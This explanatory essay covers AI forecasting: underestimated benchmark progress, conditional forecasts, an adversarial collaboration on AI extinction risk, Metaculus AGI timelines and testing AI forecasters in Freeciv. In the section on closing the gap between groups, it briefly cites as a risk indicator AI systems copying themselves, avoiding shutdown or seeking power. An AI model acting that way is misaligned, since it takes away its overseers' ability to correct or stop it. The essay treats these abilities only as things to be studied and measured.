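The 2021 Hypermind forecasts for MATH and MMLU failed more clearly than the expert forecasts in the 2022 tournament, because both results fell in the far tails of the Hypermind forecasts. The tournament experts gave the three language benchmark results probabilities of 21% to 44%, and events with probabilities like these should happen often if the forecaster is calibrated. Their 8.6% for the Olympiad is harder to excuse, but showing that events they call 8.6% likely happen too often would take many more independent questions.

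### Bad luck or a bad method

Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations for the underestimates. One explanation, held by some forecasting experts, is that there is no special problem. Some events given a 5% chance should happen, and because AI results are correlated, several can happen at once. On this view, people made one large correlated error about AI between 2022 and 2026, and future errors should be more balanced.

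Others think the usual method of starting from base rates works badly for AI. The Millennium Prize forecast looks like an example. The Clay Institute named seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of them before September 2026, which implies about a 4% chance each year that any problem on the list is solved. The forecast of 5% is close to that rate, although the forecasters may have reached it another way. People who relied on a theory, such as the idea that AI improves predictably as companies use more computing power, would have put less weight on the history of mathematics.

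The repeated misses are some evidence that forecasters weren't just unlucky. Forecasters were surprised in 2022, and many LEAP panelists were surprised again in late 2025, after three years to learn from the first miss. But that is only two surprises, and the second has a reasonable explanation. Todd says that when AI began to improve faster in 2024, nobody could tell whether the new pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible hedge at the time, and it would have looked good if progress had slowed.

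Forecasts of FrontierMath scores can be compared more directly. Early in 2025, the median respondent to AI Digest's survey correctly forecast a score of 40% by the end of that year. Months later, most LEAP panelists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. It is hard to explain by luck alone why one group foresaw a result that surprised the other. But the two surveys may have shown respondents different starting scores, since OpenAI had reported about 24% for o3, while Epoch's own tests of that model gave no more than 18.7%.

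Todd also blames a mistake about exponential growth. He came to think that when benchmark scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. After a score rises from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who expects it to gain two points each period would predict 10% after three more periods, while one who expects it to keep doubling would predict 32%. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected this mistake and put more weight on the faster trend.

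These points suggest that many forecasters gave too much weight to slow historical rates, at least on benchmarks. They do not show that following a trend is always better. Metaculus forecasters overestimated growth in computing power and research papers, as did those who expected SWE-bench Verified to reach 88%. A trend is also a kind of base rate, so forecasters still have to decide which past data to use.

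The best AI systems now rival superforecasters on ForecastBench, but AI systems have also underestimated AI progress, according to Astral Codex Ten. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute said that telling a model to assume rapid progress does not help, because the model just raises all its AI forecasts without working out what rapid progress would imply.

Raising every AI forecast now would make the next set too high if the underestimates were bad luck, but leaving the forecasts alone would repeat the error if the method is at fault. Organisers can test which explanation is right by recording a simple trend projection next to the crowd's forecast before each question opens, and scoring both on other subjects as well as benchmarks. They would need several years of results, since one year of rapid progress could make the trend look better on every question at once.

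## Whether long-run forecasts change when indicators resolve

Once an indicator resolves, a forecaster should change her forecast on the target question to the one she gave beforehand for that outcome. Few people have written down such conditional forecasts about AI, and most of the indicators they chose will not resolve before 2030.

### The consistency rule

As in the VOI calculations, her two conditional figures must average out to the forecast she holds today. With U again for a yes on the target question and C for a yes on the indicator, the rule is

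P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Suppose a forecaster gives the target event a 10% chance and the indicator a 25% chance of resolving yes. She would raise her forecast for the event to 22% after a yes and lower it to 6% after a no. These figures are consistent because 0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10%. A no is more likely but would change her forecast by only 4 points, compared with 12 for a yes.

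She would break the rule if she planned to rise to 22% after a yes but stay at 10% after a no. Her expected forecast would then be 13%, so she should already be at 13%. People can also state consistent figures and then ignore them. On an indicator like this one, a worried forecaster who accepts every yes and explains away every no will gain an average of 3 points, whatever is happening in the world, and a sceptic who does the opposite will lose 3.

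One resolved indicator isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster is favouring her existing view when she updates her long-run forecast, since she may have learned other things while waiting for it to resolve. Over many indicators, the effects of other news should roughly cancel out, so a steady drift towards the view she already favoured would be hard to explain by other news.

### Eight weeks of argument

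In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks looking for indicators that would change their minds. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out where they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises the project. The institute's researchers published the full report in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published it in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

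The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group consisted of 11 specialists. The researchers found them through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

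The target question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even the concerned group's change came from the debate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave as their reason the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

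Misunderstanding does not seem to be the cause, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Similar stubbornness occurs in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Closing 5% of a gap

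The best indicator for reducing disagreement between the groups was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Finding such abilities would influence sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. The concerned group would be reassured if no such abilities were found, because AI would have improved for years without showing them. For a typical pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

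The consistency rule helps to explain why the figure is so small. Each person's expected future forecast equals today's forecast. If two people agree on an indicator's chances, and the more worried one will stay more worried whatever the answer, they should expect the gap between them to stay the same on average. An indicator can only be expected to narrow the gap if they disagree about how likely it is, as in this invented example:

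| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the indicator resolves yes | 80% | 20% | |
| Catastrophe: forecast today | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| Catastrophe: forecast after a yes | 27% | 3.4% | 23.6 |
| Catastrophe: forecast after a no | 17% | 0.4% | 16.6 |

Both sets of figures satisfy the rule. The concerned forecaster expects the gap to shrink to 22.2 points because she thinks a yes is likely and will raise the sceptic's forecast. The sceptic expects it to shrink to 18 because he thinks a no is likely and will lower hers. The institute was exploring a measure of such shifts, called counterpart credences, which shows how far one side's forecast would move on average if the other side were right about the indicator's chances. By this measure, the concerned forecaster's average forecast would fall to 19% and the sceptic's would rise to 2.8%.

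Measuring the gap in percentage points also hides large changes in sceptics' forecasts. If their median rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, the gap would shrink by only about one point.

Some indicators were more useful within a single group. In each group, at least half the participants had a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle revealing whether AI had caused a catastrophe. In the institute's two examples of this, the indicator has a 20% chance of resolving yes. A concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no. A sceptic's would rise from 1% to 3.37% after a yes and fall to 0.41% after a no. But the groups mostly favoured different questions. The concerned group wanted to know about alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many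 measures of AI capability mattered little to either group.

One indicator that mattered to both was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks it mattered mainly because a peer's change of mind would suggest surprising news, though deference could also play a part. It is a poor indicator for a dashboard, because no one will change their mind if everyone waits for their peers to do so first.

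### 2045 or 2450

The groups agreed more about the distant future than about this century:

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

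An indicator of whether very capable AI is coming could do little to settle this dispute, because nearly everyone already expected it by 2100 and the groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics expected a long delay before AI became dominant. Some thought that it would also need physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. They tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Questions that resolve by 2030 can cover little of a process that the sceptics expect to take four centuries.

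The table makes the agreement over 1,000 years look more impressive than it is. "Severe harm" also covers the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, so the researchers widened the outcome as well as the period, and either change could have produced the agreement. The dates in the last row are also hard to interpret because it is unclear what counts as AI having "displaced" humans. A reader of the summary asked whether the term would apply if people merely took the advice of AI systems that served them well.

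Another reader argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. This has some merit, but those records come from short-term questions, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the institute's 2022 tournament. Once most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, the groups' near-term records can be compared. The institute leaves open how much a better record should increase trust in a group's forecast for 2100.

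### The same panel nine months later

LEAP asked its panel about AI's impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times, so the changes are not due to new panelists joining. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered 8 the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

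About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. If those shares refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, roughly 40 people moved up that far and 29 moved down. A difference that large would occur by chance more than one time in five. The averages are better evidence of a real shift because they use everyone's answers.

The rise of 0.2 levels was in the direction one would expect, since several benchmark results beat the panel's forecasts that year. But nobody can tell whether it was the right size, because the panelists made no conditional forecasts in 2025 of how far, for example, a given FrontierMath score would change their views.

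The 2026 survey provides a starting point for AGI forecasts. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date is conditional on that agreement, their two medians together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by then (half of 80%), rather than 50%.

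### Metaculus's moving dates

Metaculus has run two questions on AGI since 2020. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, wrote the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). Their medians have moved in both directions:

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
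|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Early September 2026 | – | February 2033 |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The general AI figure for February 2026 comes from a copy saved by Longterm Wiki, and the September figure comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. The February 2025 figure may be somewhat older than the copy that contains it.

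Benchmark scores rose throughout this period, yet until the autumn of 2026 both dates were later than at the start, partly because time had passed. In August 2025, the crowd gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by January 9, 2026, a 50% chance by April 2027 and a 75% chance by June 2030. The question was still open after the January date. A forecaster who changed nothing else would drop the 25% that had expired, and her new median would be the date by which her old forecast reached 62.5%, probably in 2028. The July 2026 median of August 2028 is therefore close to what the consistency rule requires of someone who learned only that weakly general AI had not yet arrived, although a year of record scores might have moved the date earlier.

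Expired probability explains less of the three-year delay on the general AI question, because three quarters of the probability in the February 2025 copy lay after October 2026. Unlike LEAP's comparison, this comparison of medians does not follow the same people, and the crowd grew from about 1,500 forecasters to 1,800 by October 2025.

The strict criteria probably matter too. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* says the harder question requires a single system to fool a judge who is actively trying to expose it, show expertise in many fields, and have robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions. Better mathematics scores are little evidence of progress in robotics. Even so, the crowd's median forecast moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year.

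Other forecasters may have expected the scores to rise. Someone who gives a benchmark result a 90% chance, and would put the target at 42% if it happens and 22% if it doesn't, starts at 40% and moves up only two points when it happens. This explanation is weaker for the crowds that underestimated benchmark scores. Forecasters who expect the same scores can also disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who argues that AGI is decades away. They differ largely over how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, so a new record might not change either forecast.

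By late October 2026, Metaculus users had, in about seven weeks, moved up their forecast date for general AI by more than two years. The change followed the release of GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, though the timing alone isn't enough to tell what changed their minds.

In the October figures, the crowd also gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of having arrived by September 23, a month before the reading, although the question was still open. Some users may think that a system already qualifies and that Metaculus will confirm it later. Others may not have updated their forecasts. Anyone who is sure that no system has qualified would again discard that 25%, which would move the median from September 2027 to some time in 2028.

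The median forecast on a third Metaculus question has the first superintelligent AI arriving 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Adding medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the total, only 357 people answered this question, and a superintelligent system might still fail the test with the car. Even so, someone planning around these dates would need to decide which to believe.

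Organisers could learn much more by asking the same people for both conditional forecasts shortly before an indicator resolves and for their target forecast soon afterwards. A short gap leaves less time for other news to affect the forecasts, which is also why CruxBench compares market prices only a day either side of a resolution. The answers would still depend on how willing people are to reconsider a question about 2100 because of one result.

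### A law that goes with catastrophe and prevents it

A conditional forecast is the probability of the target event given that the indicator resolves yes. It differs from a causal forecast, which is the probability of the event if someone made the indicator resolve yes. Learning that the indicator resolved yes can raise the probability of the event even when making it resolve yes would lower it, and vice versa.

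Suppose that AI turns out to be either dangerous or fairly safe, and that governments mostly pass strict safety laws when they see danger. The numbers are invented:

| | Dangerous AI (30% likely) | Safer AI (70% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the law | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe without it | 30% | 2% |

The law reduces the risk in both cases. But it passes mostly in dangerous worlds, so the chance of catastrophe is 16% where it passes and only 4% where it doesn't. If governments passed the law regardless of the danger, the risk would be 6.7%, compared with 10.4% if they never passed it.

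Someone who learns only that the law has passed should raise their forecast to 16%, because its passage is a sign of danger. Conditional forecasts are therefore right for choosing indicators, reading a dashboard and updating the target question. A legislator deciding how to vote or a foundation deciding whether to fund a campaign needs the causal comparison of 6.7% with 10.4%. The 16% would no longer be a good guide if governments began passing such laws for reasons unrelated to danger, such as improving their score on a readiness index.

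Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasting researchers have suggested building a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the example, forecasters would compare worlds with and without the law separately for dangerous and safer AI, which would show that the law helps. A large conditional tree has too many combinations of background facts for a person to work through, but an AI system could do it easily. The method works only if the background facts include everything that affects both the law and the risk. It can also go wrong if they include too much. For example, holding fixed the number of accidents after the law passed would hide any good the law did by preventing accidents.

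### Testing AI systems in a strategy game

For this to work, AI systems would have to be good at conditional questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around 2025 and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, apparently because the systems didn't fully grasp the concept. The institute's staff expect gradual improvement. They declined to guess whether current systems are better than the average smart person, but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. This account is second-hand and includes no figures, and a proper benchmark was still in preparation. Companies such as FutureSearch and Mantic already offer customers conditional forecasts.

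Conditional forecasts are slow to test because they can be scored only if their condition is met. If each condition has a 20% chance, about four in five of these forecasts will never be scored. Conditional prediction markets have the same problem and must refund bets when the condition isn't met. Causal forecasts are even harder to test because once a law passes, for example, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

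The institute plans to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can replay a game from the same saved position many times, which gives the true probability of each outcome. They can also change one thing, such as a decision to go to war, and replay the game to measure the effect. They can then score an AI system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts against known answers.

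Real events are harder to forecast than a game with fixed rules, but Astral Codex Ten argues that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions might be similar in both. That is plausible if the systems mainly struggle to understand conditional questions. It is less plausible if they mainly struggle to understand how the world works, because a system can learn the rules of Freeciv from a manual but has no equivalent guide to how governments will respond to dangerous AI.
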